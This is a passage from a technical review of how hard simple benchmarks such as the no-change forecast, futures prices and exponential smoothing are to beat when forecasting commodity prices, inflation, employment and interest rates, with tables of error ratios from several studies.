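| 24 | 0.52 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 0.079 |

*RMSE ratio to the no-change forecast, for the logarithm of the price.*

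The no-change forecast was the most accurate at one, three and six months. At two years the power law had about half the error of the no-change forecast. It typically missed by a factor of 2.2, compared with 4.7 for no change and 76 for exponential smoothing with an undamped trend. The drift and trend forecasts did badly because they projected earlier growth rates while growth was slowing. Simple exponential smoothing would probably have stayed close to the no-change forecast, since daily closing prices contain little noise to average out.

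Baquero and Menezes report that, at horizons of 12 to 24 months, the power law significantly beat every standard time-series method they tried. Those methods all extrapolated recent growth in some way, and most did much worse than the no-change forecast. The power law's advantage over the no-change forecast was not significant at the 5% level at any horizon.

With eleven forecast origins for a single asset, the test could easily miss a real difference. But the power law also had the benefit of hindsight, because its supporters proposed it after seeing much of the price history it describes. Its estimated exponent also varies nearly threefold depending on the start date used to calculate Bitcoin's age. A more flexible model with three waves of growth fitted the past much better than the power law, but its two-year error was 19% higher than that of the no-change forecast.

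## How hard the benchmarks are to beat for commodity prices

Commodity prices should sometimes be easier to predict than exchange rates or share prices, because people use commodities up as well as trade them. When a drought or a war causes a shortage, everyone may expect the price to fall once supplies recover, and the no-change forecast ignores that expectation. Kwas and Rubaszek (2021), in *Forecasting Commodity Prices*, therefore ask whether it is the right benchmark for commodities. They test two alternatives that are almost as simple, the futures price and a forecast that the price will return to its historical average. Each beats the no-change forecast for some commodities but not others.

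### What a futures price contains

The theory of storage links the futures price F for delivery in a year to the spot price S, the price for immediate delivery:

F = S × (1 + interest rate + storage cost − convenience yield)

The convenience yield is the benefit of having the commodity at hand. For example, a refinery with its own stocks of oil can keep running when supplies are short. Suppose oil costs $80, the annual interest rate is 4% and a year's storage costs 3% of the price. When stocks are plentiful, the convenience yield is close to zero and the one-year futures price is $85.60. In a shortage, the convenience yield might rise to 20%, and the futures price would be $69.60. Traders call it contango when the futures price is above the current price, and backwardation when it is below.

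Storage limits how far the futures price can exceed the spot price. If the gap were larger than the cost of storage and interest, traders could buy oil today, store it and sell it forward at a guaranteed profit. Nothing similar limits how far the spot price can exceed the futures price in a shortage, because nobody can use next year's harvest this year. Large, predictable price falls can therefore persist even when all traders are well informed.

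A futures price is not a pure forecast. Producers may accept a lower price to insure themselves against a fall, so the futures price can include a risk premium. Contracts for distant dates may also trade too rarely for their prices to reflect all the available information.

### Futures against the no-change forecast

Kwas and Rubaszek compared the two forecasts for WTI and Brent crude oil, natural gas, copper, gold, silver, wheat and maize. At the end of each month from December 1999 to February 2021, they made forecasts one to twelve months ahead, using the contract closest to delivery as the spot price. All the prices are end-of-month values, so averaging can't distort the comparison.

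The futures price was more accurate on average than the no-change forecast, often significantly so. The gain was usually small but exceeded 10% of the RMSE for some commodities and horizons. It was largest for gold and natural gas. For copper, wheat and maize, the no-change forecast was hard to beat.

The gains for gold and gas may have simple explanations. Gold is cheap to store and rarely scarce, so its futures price is roughly the spot price plus interest. Using the futures price as a forecast is much like adding drift to a random walk, which helps when a price rises as much as gold's did over this period, about sixfold. Natural gas is usually more expensive in winter, and futures prices reflect that pattern. A model that beats the no-change forecast for gas may be capturing only this seasonal pattern.

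Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, show that the result depends on how far the futures price is from the spot price. They studied 12 commodities from 2005, using prices on the last trading day of each month, and left out months in which the two prices were within 5% of each other, when the two forecasts are nearly the same.

| Commodity and horizon | Futures at least 15% below spot | 5–15% below | 5–15% above | At least 15% above |
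|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent oil, 6 months | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Brent oil, 12 months | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Natural gas, 3 months | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Natural gas, 12 months | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Maize, 3 months | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Maize, 8 months | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Wheat, 3 months | 2.47 | 1.44 | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| Wheat, 8 months | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
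| Median, all commodities and horizons | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

*RMSE ratio of the futures price to the no-change forecast.*

When futures prices differ from spot prices by 5% to 15%, futures are only slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast. When the gap is larger, they typically reduce the RMSE by more than a quarter. Gaps that large are uncommon, so some of these ratios, including the 2.47 for wheat, are probably based on a few episodes. For industrial metals, which are easy to store, futures prices rarely differ much from spot prices, so the choice between the two benchmarks hardly matters.

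Haag and colleagues also regress the percentage change in the spot price on the percentage gap between futures and spot:

change in spot price = α + β × gap + error

If futures prices were unbiased forecasts, α would be 0 and β would be 1. Tests reject this at the 10% level for 15 of 21 combinations of commodity and horizon. A biased forecast can still beat the no-change forecast. The algebra in the first section shows that it does if the average product of the gap and the actual change exceeds half the average squared gap. When α is close to zero, this means β must be above 0.5.

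For Brent oil, β is between 1.2 and 2.0, so futures prices point in the right direction but understate the move. For wheat, it is 0.22 at three months, 0.30 at six and 0.68 at the longest horizon, which explains why wheat futures forecast poorly at short horizons. A forecaster could correct for this at three months by using only about a fifth of the gap between wheat futures and spot prices, but Haag and colleagues estimated these coefficients on the full sample, so nobody could have known them in advance.

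The other two benchmarks are less useful. One assumes the latest percentage change will repeat, so its three-month forecast uses the change over the last three months. Futures beat it easily, with median RMSE ratios between 0.32 and 0.71. But if prices followed a random walk, the no-change forecast would also have a ratio of 0.71 against it. The other benchmark reverses part of the latest change. It did about as well as futures when the gap was moderate, with ratios of 0.98 and 0.99, though its coefficients were estimated on the full sample, which gave it an advantage.

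Earlier studies disagree about when futures prices improve forecasts. Reeve and Vigfusson's *Evaluating the forecasting performance of commodity futures prices* (2011) found that futures generally beat the random walk, particularly when the gap between futures and spot prices was large. *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?*, an IMF study of ten commodities at horizons of up to two years, also found futures hard to beat, but it found no link between their accuracy and the size of the gap. Chinn and Coibion (2014) found that futures worked better for energy and farm products than for metals, with oil weaker than other energy. The finding on farm products contrasts with Kwas and Rubaszek's results for wheat and maize, so a forecaster would be unwise to drop the no-change forecast for any commodity on the evidence of one study.

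The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest oil supply shock in history, will be a hard test of how well futures predict oil prices. Oil futures rose much less than many people expected, and prices for later delivery fell far below the spot price. The twelve-month results of Haag and colleagues include no forecasts made after July 2025, so they don't show how well futures predicted prices after the closure.

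### Real prices and the return to an average

The argument for mean reversion applies to real prices. When copper is expensive in real terms, mining companies open new mines and manufacturers switch to other materials, which eventually lowers the price. When it is cheap, mines close. The adjustment can take years, so it should matter more for a five-year forecast than for next month's. Statistical tests tend to show reversion for metals but give mixed results for farm products, and for oil it may appear only over very long periods.

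Kwas and Rubaszek model it with local projections, which are separate regressions for each horizon. With p for the logarithm of the real price,

p(t+h) − p(t) = a(h) + b(h) × p(t) + error

A negative b(h) means that a high price tends to fall over the next h months. The data come from the World Bank and start in 1980 for most commodities. The forecasts run 1 to 60 months ahead and use the same eight commodities and forecast origins as before. On average, the model was more accurate than the no-change forecast, with RMSE gains of up to 20%, mostly at longer horizons. The gains were largest for silver, copper and wheat, but the no-change forecast did better for oil and gold.

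Kwas and Rubaszek also tried an autoregression, which assumes the gap between the price and its average shrinks by the same share every month. This model beat the no-change forecast for every commodity except gold. It did better than the local projections for oil, perhaps because it needs far fewer estimates. Twenty years of data contain only four separate five-year periods for estimating a five-year local projection, whereas the autoregression uses every monthly change.

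The autoregression also gives a simple formula for the gain one should expect. Let V be the variance of the log price around its average and ρ the share of the gap that remains after a month. The no-change forecast then has an MSE of 2(1 − ρʰ)V, and a forecast that knows the average and ρ has an MSE of (1 − ρ²ʰ)V. Dividing the second by the first gives

MSE ratio = (1 + ρʰ)/2

The ratio of mean squared errors starts close to 1 and can't fall below 0.5, which corresponds to an RMSE ratio of 0.71. The next table gives the RMSE ratios if half of any gap between the price and its average closes in three years, first with a known average and then with one estimated from 20 years of data. Because the price returns to its average so slowly, 20 years of data provide only about as much information about the average as three independent observations.

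| Months ahead | Reversion, known average | Reversion, estimated average | Last day's price, no reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

*Theoretical RMSE ratio to the last monthly average. The last column assumes a daily random walk.*

The last column matters because Kwas and Rubaszek's real prices and no-change forecast are both monthly averages. At horizons of less than about six months, a forecaster would gain more by starting from the last day's price than by allowing for slow mean reversion. A short-horizon win in their real-price test therefore isn't evidence that mean reversion beats the best no-change forecast. At two to five years, the choice of starting price hardly matters, so averaging can't explain a 20% gain.

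The long-horizon test covers only about 21 years, or four separate five-year periods, and most commodities went through the same boom in the 2000s and the same decline after it. A model that forecasts a fall whenever prices are high would do well on that history. Mean reversion is economically plausible for copper and wheat, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Oil-price expectations in turbulent periods

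If the risk premium makes futures prices biased, removing it should improve the forecast. *Oil price expectations in explosive phases* (Kruse-Becher and Letixerant, 2025) evaluates forecasts of the WTI price that do this. It estimates the premium from the pattern of futures prices across delivery dates and subtracts it, leaving an estimate of the price the market expects. The paper compares these expectations, and the forecasts of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), with the no-change forecast from June 2007 to August 2022.

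| Months ahead | Market expectation, MSE ratio | Diebold–Mariano statistic | EIA forecast, MSE ratio | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.905 | 1.33 | 0.896 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 0.821 | 1.68 | 1.038 | −0.48 |
| 9 | 0.742 | 1.81 | 0.959 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.670 | 2.10 | 0.877 | 1.77 |

*Positive statistics favour the forecast over no change.*

A 33% lower MSE at twelve months is a large gain, but it is only just significant because 15 years contain few independent twelve-month periods. The method had already achieved the lowest MSE among many alternatives on data from 1997 to 2018, which overlap with most of this test, so selection may explain some of its advantage. The three-month gains may partly reflect a weak benchmark. If the no-change forecast is a monthly average, just replacing it with the last day's price would give an MSE ratio of about 0.88.

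Kruse-Becher and Letixerant then examine when the no-change forecast does better by regressing the loss differences on conditions known when the forecast is made. These include how far the oil price is above its three-year high, how much volatility traders expect, and an indicator of explosive growth, in which each rise tends to be larger than the last.

They find that the no-change forecast does relatively well near the start of a steep rise. Suppose oil has climbed from $80 to $100, the market expects it to fall back to $90, and it goes on to $120. The no-change forecast misses by $20 and the market by $30. Around the peak and during the fall that follows, the market is right to expect lower prices and becomes much more accurate than the no-change forecast. These conditions explain 26% to 59% of the variation in relative accuracy, depending on the horizon. The EIA forecasts follow a similar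 pattern.

The evidence for switching between the two forecasts accordingly is weak. Kruse-Becher and Letixerant chose the explanatory variables on the full sample, and the results depend heavily on the price swings of 2007–08, 2014, 2020 and 2022. A forecaster at the start of a rise also doesn't know how long it will last. The results also suggest that a candidate's average gain over the no-change forecast may come almost entirely from a few price collapses.

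### Models with more predictors

Futures prices are a demanding benchmark for a multivariate model. In *Forecasting Industrial Commodity Prices*, Arroyo Marioli, Khadan and colleagues (2023) compared six approaches the World Bank could use to forecast the prices of oil, aluminium, copper, lead, nickel, tin and zinc. Futures prices and correlations with a single other variable did well at short horizons, while averages of professional forecasts and a large model of the world economy did better at long horizons. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues thought the strength of Bayesian VARs was in exploring scenarios, such as how a recession in China would affect copper prices.

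By contrast, the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook, April 2023* reports that futures prices often led to large errors for seven industrial commodities, and that multivariate time-series models tended to beat them. The horizon may partly explain the difference, since the outlook's summary combines all horizons.

Exchange rates are among the more promising predictors. If traders expect the price of copper to rise, they may buy Chilean pesos today, because Chile exports so much copper. The peso can then help predict the copper price, much as exchange rates helped predict fundamentals in Engel and West's tests. Several studies cited by Kwas and Rubaszek find such links for oil, precious metals and industrial metals.

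Broader tests are less encouraging. *Regime-dependent commodity price dynamics* (Crespo Cuaresma, Fortin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two of them. Jan Groen and Paolo Pesenti forecast ten commodity price indices using exchange rates and a large set of economic variables, and found no strong evidence of an improvement on random walks or autoregressions. They wrote that "there is no obvious winner" (quoted in Econbrowser's *Forecasting Commodity Prices*). Antonio Gargano and Allan Timmermann, using data from 1947 to 2010, found that exchange rates had some predictive power at horizons of one month and one quarter, and industrial production at one year. *The Predictive Performance of Commodity Futures Risk Factors* (Ahmed and Tsvetanov, 2016) found only weak evidence that models with two risk factors beat a random walk with drift in forecasting monthly returns on futures contracts.

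### Farm prices

Farm prices might suit multivariate models better, because governments publish data on harvests and stocks. In *Agricultural commodity price dynamics and their determinants*, Crespo-Cuaresma, Hlouskova and Obersteiner (2021) forecast wheat, soybean and maize prices one to twelve months ahead. They compared autoregressions with VARs and with error-correction models, which pull the series back towards a long-run relationship. Data on supply, demand and the wider economy systematically helped predict prices, while financial variables helped less.

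This supports using other series, but Crespo-Cuaresma and colleagues, like de Silva, chose among the models by their accuracy on the same out-of-sample forecasts.

The 2024 study of commodity indices has the same problem on a larger scale. It uses monthly data from 1980 to 2018 on agriculture and livestock as well as energy and metals, and compares a random walk with autoregressions, VARs, error-correction models and threshold models. A threshold model switches between two sets of coefficients when a variable such as inflation crosses a certain value. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues report overwhelming evidence that this switching improves forecasts for all the indices.

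The threshold models were chosen by trying every combination of lags and threshold variables and keeping the one that forecast best. With nine possible threshold variables, up to twelve lags of each and up to three lags of the price, the simplest threshold model alone has 324 versions, while the random walk has one. Even if all 324 were useless, the best could beat the random walk by luck.

Evidence on single crops can be just as fragile. In a bachelor's thesis on feed barley, Auf chose a VAR with a German business-confidence index because it had the lowest average forecast error. The model tended to beat the random walk at horizons of one to six months, but the difference was not significant in every period.

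### European carbon allowances

A carbon allowance permits a company in the European Union's trading system to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies can hold allowances at almost no cost, so allowance prices should behave more like share prices than like wheat prices. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless report gains over the random walk for forecasts up to a week ahead in *Do Carbon Price Forecasts Improve Compliance Procurement?*

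A neural network forecast the daily closing price of the nearest December futures contract one to five trading days ahead, using inputs such as energy prices, share prices and the time left until companies must hand in allowances. The model was fixed using data up to April 2025 and tested on 169 forecast origins from May to December. It had a lower RMSE than all fourteen benchmarks at every horizon.

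| Days ahead | MSE ratio to no change | p-value against the best benchmark | No-change MSE, one day = 1 | The same for a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.207 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.224 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 0.032 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.019 | 2.98 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 0.289 | 3.55 | 5 |

The design is careful, but the evidence is weaker than the list of wins suggests. A joint test of all five horizons against the best benchmark at each gave a p-value of 0.106. The fourth column, calculated from the published errors, suggests that the gain came from daily price movements partly reversing within the week. At five days, the no-change forecast's MSE was only 3.55 times its one-day value, instead of the five times expected for a random walk.

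Exponential smoothing exploits partial reversal, but it was not among the fourteen benchmarks. The reversal may also have been chance. The five-day figure is 71% of what a random walk implies, and it would typically vary by about 17 percentage points in a sample of this size. Eight months of data is too little to tell whether the pattern will last.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a company that has to buy 100,000 allowances within a few days. With a window extending five days ahead, following the forecasts cost 0.385% less than buying equal amounts every day, but only 0.079% less than buying everything at once, a difference that was not significant. A company with no forecast could therefore have got about four-fifths of the saving by buying everything at once.

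### Which benchmark for which price

No single benchmark suits all commodities. The no-change forecast belongs in every comparison, and the table shows what to add to it.

| Price to forecast | Horizon | Starting value for no change | Additional benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and petrol, nominal | Up to 12 months | Last closing price | Futures price, especially if it is more than 5% from spot |
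| Natural gas, nominal | Up to 12 months | Last closing price | Futures price, which also allows for the seasons |
| Gold, nominal | Up to 12 months | Last closing price | Futures price or a random walk with drift |
| Copper and other industrial metals, nominal | Up to 12 months | Last closing price | Usually none, since futures are close to spot |
| Wheat and maize, nominal | Up to 12 months | Last closing price | Futures price, mainly beyond six months |
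| Any real monthly average | Up to 6 months | Last daily price divided by the latest price index | Futures price adjusted for expected inflation |
| Silver, copper, wheat and other real prices except gold | More than a year | Same as above | Autoregression towards the past average |
| Carbon allowances | A few days | Last closing price | Exponential smoothing |

For oil at long horizons, the autoregression is a safer addition than local projections, which lost to the no-change forecast. Neither form of mean reversion helped for gold, so the no-change forecast of its real price is harder to beat.

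The additional benchmark can change how we interpret a forecast that beats the no-change forecast. Suppose a VAR forecasts the real copper price two years ahead with an RMSE 6% lower than the no-change forecast's. In the example with a three-year half-life, an autoregression with an estimated average would achieve the same 6% reduction using only past copper prices, so the other series in the VAR would have added nothing to the forecast.

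## How hard the benchmarks are to beat for inflation, output and interest rates

Nobody trades inflation, output or employment directly, so traders don't remove predictable movements in them as they do in share prices. For employment, models beat simple benchmarks by a wide margin. For American inflation, models based on unemployment or output have mostly failed to beat them since the mid-1980s, and for interest rates the results depend heavily on how the model treats persistence. The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal for these series, since the same inflation forecast can have half the error of one simple method and a larger error than another.

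### Last year's inflation or last quarter's

Economists have long forecast inflation with the Phillips curve, a relationship in which inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared three sets of these forecasts over the previous 15 years with a benchmark that assumed inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. None of the forecasts was more accurate than the benchmark, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?*, the benchmark was also about as accurate as the Federal Reserve staff's real-time forecasts from 1984 to 1996.

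This benchmark is a no-change forecast of annual inflation, but it differs from carrying forward the latest quarterly figure. Suppose quarterly inflation follows the local-level model, with a noise variance of 1 and level changes with a variance of q. As an estimate of the current level,

error variance of last quarter's figure = 1

error variance of the past year's average = 1/4 + (7/8)q

Averaging the past four quarters cuts the noise variance to one-fourth of its value for a single quarter. But the latest change in the level is missing from three of those quarters, the change before it from two, and the one before that from one. If q is the variance of each change divided by the noise variance of a single quarter, these omissions add (9 + 4 + 1)/16, or 7/8, of q to the relative error variance. The past year's average is therefore a better starting point than the latest quarter if q is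 below 6/7.

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, estimated this model for the U.S. GDP price index. The noise hardly changed after 1984, but movements in the level became much smaller.

| | 1960–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of level changes | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio q | 1.91 | 0.18 |
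| Best smoothing parameter | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| MSE, last quarter's figure | 2.11 | 0.59 |
| MSE, past year's average | 2.52 | 0.37 |
| MSE, exponential smoothing | 1.99 | 0.35 |

*The last three rows are expected errors for average inflation over the next four quarters, calculated from the estimates above, in squared percentage points.*

After 1984, forecasting inflation with its average over the past year should give an MSE 37% lower than forecasting it with last quarter's figure, and only 7% higher than the best smoothing forecast. Before 1984, the past-year average should be the least accurate of the three. Atkeson and Ohanian, who used this average as their benchmark, therefore chose one that suited the period they studied.

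### The Phillips curve against two benchmarks

Stock and Watson tested Phillips-curve forecasts in both periods. For one of these forecasts, they added the unemployment rate to an autoregression for inflation. The next table compares that forecast with average inflation over the past year and with exponential smoothing, whose parameter they re-estimated each quarter on the latest ten years of data.

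| Quarters ahead | 1970–83, ratio to past year's average | 1970–83, ratio to smoothing | 1984–2004, ratio to past year's average | 1984–2004, ratio to smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 2.12 | 2.05 |

*MSE ratios of the unemployment-based forecast, calculated from Stock and Watson's results.*

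In the earlier period, the unemployment model's one-quarter MSE was 56% lower than that of the past year's average but 4% higher than that of smoothing. Most of the model's apparent success at short horizons came from the average's slow response to large changes in the level of inflation. At eight quarters the model beat both benchmarks, although 14 years contain only seven separate two-year periods. After 1984 it was much less accurate than both at horizons of a year or more.

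The collapse has a fairly simple statistical explanation. In 1960–83, four lags of the gap between unemployment and its trend explained 10% of the variation in quarterly changes in inflation that past inflation left unexplained, but in 1984–2004 they explained only 4%. With about 80 observations, four useless predictors would explain about 5% by chance, so the later figure is no evidence of a link.

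The link looks stronger with hindsight. When Stock and Watson measured the trend in unemployment using both earlier and later data, the gap explained 12% in the second period and was highly significant. A Phillips curve may therefore have existed throughout, but forecasters couldn't use it because they didn't know at the time how far unemployment was from its trend.

The comparisons are also imprecise. For forecasts four quarters ahead in the period after 1984, the past year's average inflation had an MSE 0.89 times that of an autoregression, with a standard error of 0.18 on the ratio. The evidence against the Phillips curve is stronger because the same pattern appeared with output, factory capacity and building permits, and with other price indexes. But these tests aren't independent, since they cover the same years.

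### A smoothing parameter that changes

Since the best benchmark changed in the 1980s, Stock and Watson argue against using any fixed rule. In their own model, inflation is a random-walk level plus noise, as before, but both variances can change. The logarithm of each variance follows a random walk:

log variance(t) = log variance(t−1) + shock(t)

The two variances imply a smoothing parameter at each date. When surprises in inflation become more persistent, the estimated variance of the level rises, and the forecast follows new data more closely. The smoothing parameter was about 0.6 in the 1950s and 1960s, above 0.75 from the 1970s to 1983, and about 0.15 by 2004.

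| Forecast | 1970–83, 1 quarter | 1970–83, 4 quarters | 1984–2004, 1 quarter | 1984–2004, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past year's average | 1.95 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| Smoothing, fixed at 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Smoothing, fixed at 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Smoothing, re-estimated on ten years | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Changing variances | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

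*MSE ratio to an autoregression for GDP inflation.*

Each fixed parameter did well in one period and worse in the other, while the changing-variance model came close to the better one in each period. Stock and Watson used the full sample to set how fast the variances change, which gave that model some benefit of hindsight. The re-estimated smoothing rule did nearly as well without hindsight, so a forecaster who wants a simple benchmark for inflation loses little accuracy by using it. Its main weakness is that it adapts slowly after a sudden change, as in the late 1980s.

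The table also shows why an autoregression can be a weak benchmark for inflation. Smoothing is equivalent to an autoregression in the changes of inflation with infinitely many lags, whose weights shrink by a factor of one minus the smoothing parameter with each lag. With a parameter of 0.73, the fourth lag has a weight of less than 0.01, so a short autoregression is a good substitute. With a parameter of 0.34, the fourth lag still has a weight of about 0.19, so a forecaster must either leave out useful lags or estimate many coefficients.

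### What survey forecasters add

Professional forecasters have done better than these methods. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, found that surveys of professional forecasters were more accurate than a large set of models, often by a wide margin. A very simple rule did about as well. It starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves smoothly to its long-run forecast.

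Suppose surveyed forecasters put current inflation at 4% and expect 2% in the long run, and the forecast path moves from one to the other in equal steps over eight quarters. The forecast for four quarters ahead is 3%, while a no-change forecast stays at 4%. The survey adds information that past inflation doesn't provide, because forecasters have already seen fuel prices and other news from the current quarter and know about the central bank's inflation target.

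The success of this rule suggests that much of the surveys' advantage comes from the values at which their forecasts start and end. A VAR could use both values too, and one that starts from last quarter's published inflation is at a disadvantage from the outset. The surveys' advantage therefore doesn't prove that links between economic series are useless for forecasting inflation. However, a model that beats smoothing may still be less accurate than publicly available survey forecasts.

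### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The rise in inflation after the pandemic severely tested benchmarks adapted to decades of stability. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 8% and stays there. With a smoothing parameter of 0.15, the forecast is only 4.9% after four quarters, whereas the past year's average is 8%. With a parameter of 0.75, the forecast reaches 7.6% after two quarters. A model could therefore have beaten slow smoothing in these years just by responding faster.

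Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, used their pretrained network to forecast 110 components of the German consumer price index from 2021 to 2025. The network did about as well as automatically selected exponential smoothing, ARIMA models and a version of Theta when it forecast each component separately. When it forecast related components together, such as all food prices, it beat exponential smoothing for most components and dates, both 3 and 12 months ahead.

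This is fairly good evidence that related prices contained useful information about one another in these years, because the network's separate forecasts had no such advantage. The reported significance (p < 0.001) probably overstates the certainty, because energy costs and supply problems pushed up many of the 110 components at once, and five years contain only five separate twelve-month periods. The result is also about individual components rather than total inflation, for which errors that cancel across components matter less.

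A recently trained network's training data may also include the outcomes it is supposed to predict. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) raises this problem for pretrained models in general. It also cites BISTRO, a network that the Bank for International Settlements adapted to economic data, which correctly predicted that the 2021 surge would last. BISTRO's developers published it in 2026, when they knew how the surge had ended, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2021 would have been.

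### How persistence changes the benchmark

For output and interest rates, the strength of a no-change forecast depends mainly on how persistent the series is. If a series returns to a fixed average and its successive values have correlation ρ, the best forecast h periods ahead has an MSE (1 + ρʰ)/2 times that of the no-change forecast, as with commodity prices. Its MSE is 1 − ρ²ʰ times that of forecasting the historical average.

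The table uses a ρ of 0.3 for a series like quarterly GDP growth and 0.97 for one like an interest rate.

| Quarters ahead | Growth rate, ratio to no change | Growth rate, ratio to average | Interest rate, ratio to no change | Interest rate, ratio to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

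*MSE of the best forecast divided by the benchmark's, with known coefficients.*

A model of GDP growth can halve the MSE of the no-change forecast a year ahead just by forecasting the average. An equally good model of an interest rate improves on the no-change forecast by only 6% at the same horizon, but it would beat the historical average by a wide margin. The no-change forecast is harder to beat than the historical average when ρʰ is above 0.5, which for the interest rate is true at horizons of up to almost six years.

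A random walk with drift in the level of GDP is a much better benchmark for GDP growth than a no-change forecast of the growth rate, because it predicts that growth will equal its past average. For an interest rate, the natural benchmark is a no-change forecast of the level.

### A large VAR for employment, prices and interest rates

*Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions* (Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin, 2010) uses a random walk with drift as the benchmark for American employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's main policy rate). It compares VARs with 3, 7, 20 and 131 monthly variables. Each has 13 lags, so the largest has 1,704 coefficients per equation, which the paper estimates from only ten years of data at a time.

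This was possible because they used a version of the Minnesota prior and tightened it as they added variables. They set each model's tightness so that all the models fitted data from the 1960s equally well, then kept it fixed for the forecasts from 1971 to 2003. The results below also use a second prior, which pulls the VAR towards a model in changes.

| Series | Months ahead | 3 variables | 7 variables | 20 variables | 131 variables |
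|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| | 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| | 12 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | 3 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| | 12 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | 3 | 1.77 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| | 12 | 2.59 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

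*MSE ratio to a random walk with drift.*

The three-variable VAR, which had no shrinkage, did worst in almost every case. Moving from 20 to 131 variables improved the forecasts of employment but made little difference to the other two series. The larger models also shrank their coefficients more, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the extra variables.

The interest-rate results show how much shrinkage matters for a persistent series. At twelve months, the 131-variable model had a ratio of 1.93 without the second prior and 0.92 with it. Both versions used the same data, so the improvement came entirely from moving the model closer to a random walk. An 8% gain over the benchmark, measured on 33 years of overlapping twelve-month forecasts, could easily be chance.

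The large VAR's ratio of 0.40 for consumer prices is measured against a much weaker benchmark than the others for inflation. A random walk with drift in the price level forecasts that inflation will equal its average over the estimation period, in this case ten years, which was a poor guide in 1975 or 1985. If Stock and Watson's estimates for consumer prices are right, Atkeson and Ohanian's benchmark, which carries forward the past year's inflation, would have a ratio to the ten-year average of roughly 0.2 in 1960–83 and 0.4 in 1984–2004. The large VAR may therefore have been no better than Atkeson and Ohanian's benchmark.

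The employment result is more convincing. Employment growth is persistent too, so a model that uses only past employment can also beat the drift forecast. If each month's growth kept 80% of the previous month's gap from average, an autoregression in growth with known coefficients would have an MSE ratio of 0.36 at one month and 0.80 at twelve. The large VAR does slightly worse at one month but much better at twelve, where its ratio is 0.50. More persistent growth would narrow the difference at twelve months, and Bańbura and colleagues used revised data, which may favour a model with 131 series. Even so, other series probably helped forecast employment.

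### Pretrained models in real time

Carriero and colleagues ran a stricter test on 123 monthly American series from August 1999 to December 2024. At each date the models used only the figures published by then, and their forecasts were compared with figures published about six months after the month being forecast. The comparison left out January to June 2020, when the pandemic caused extreme movements.

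The models included a Bayesian VAR, a factor model (which summarizes many series in a few common movements), Chronos-2 and MACROCAST, the network that Carriero and colleagues developed. To keep future data out of MACROCAST's training, they first trained it on artificial series, then adapted it at each forecast date using simulations from models estimated on the data available at the time. The benchmark was an autoregression with one lag.

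| Series | Months ahead | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| | 12 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
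| | 12 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

*RMSE ratio to an autoregression with one lag.*

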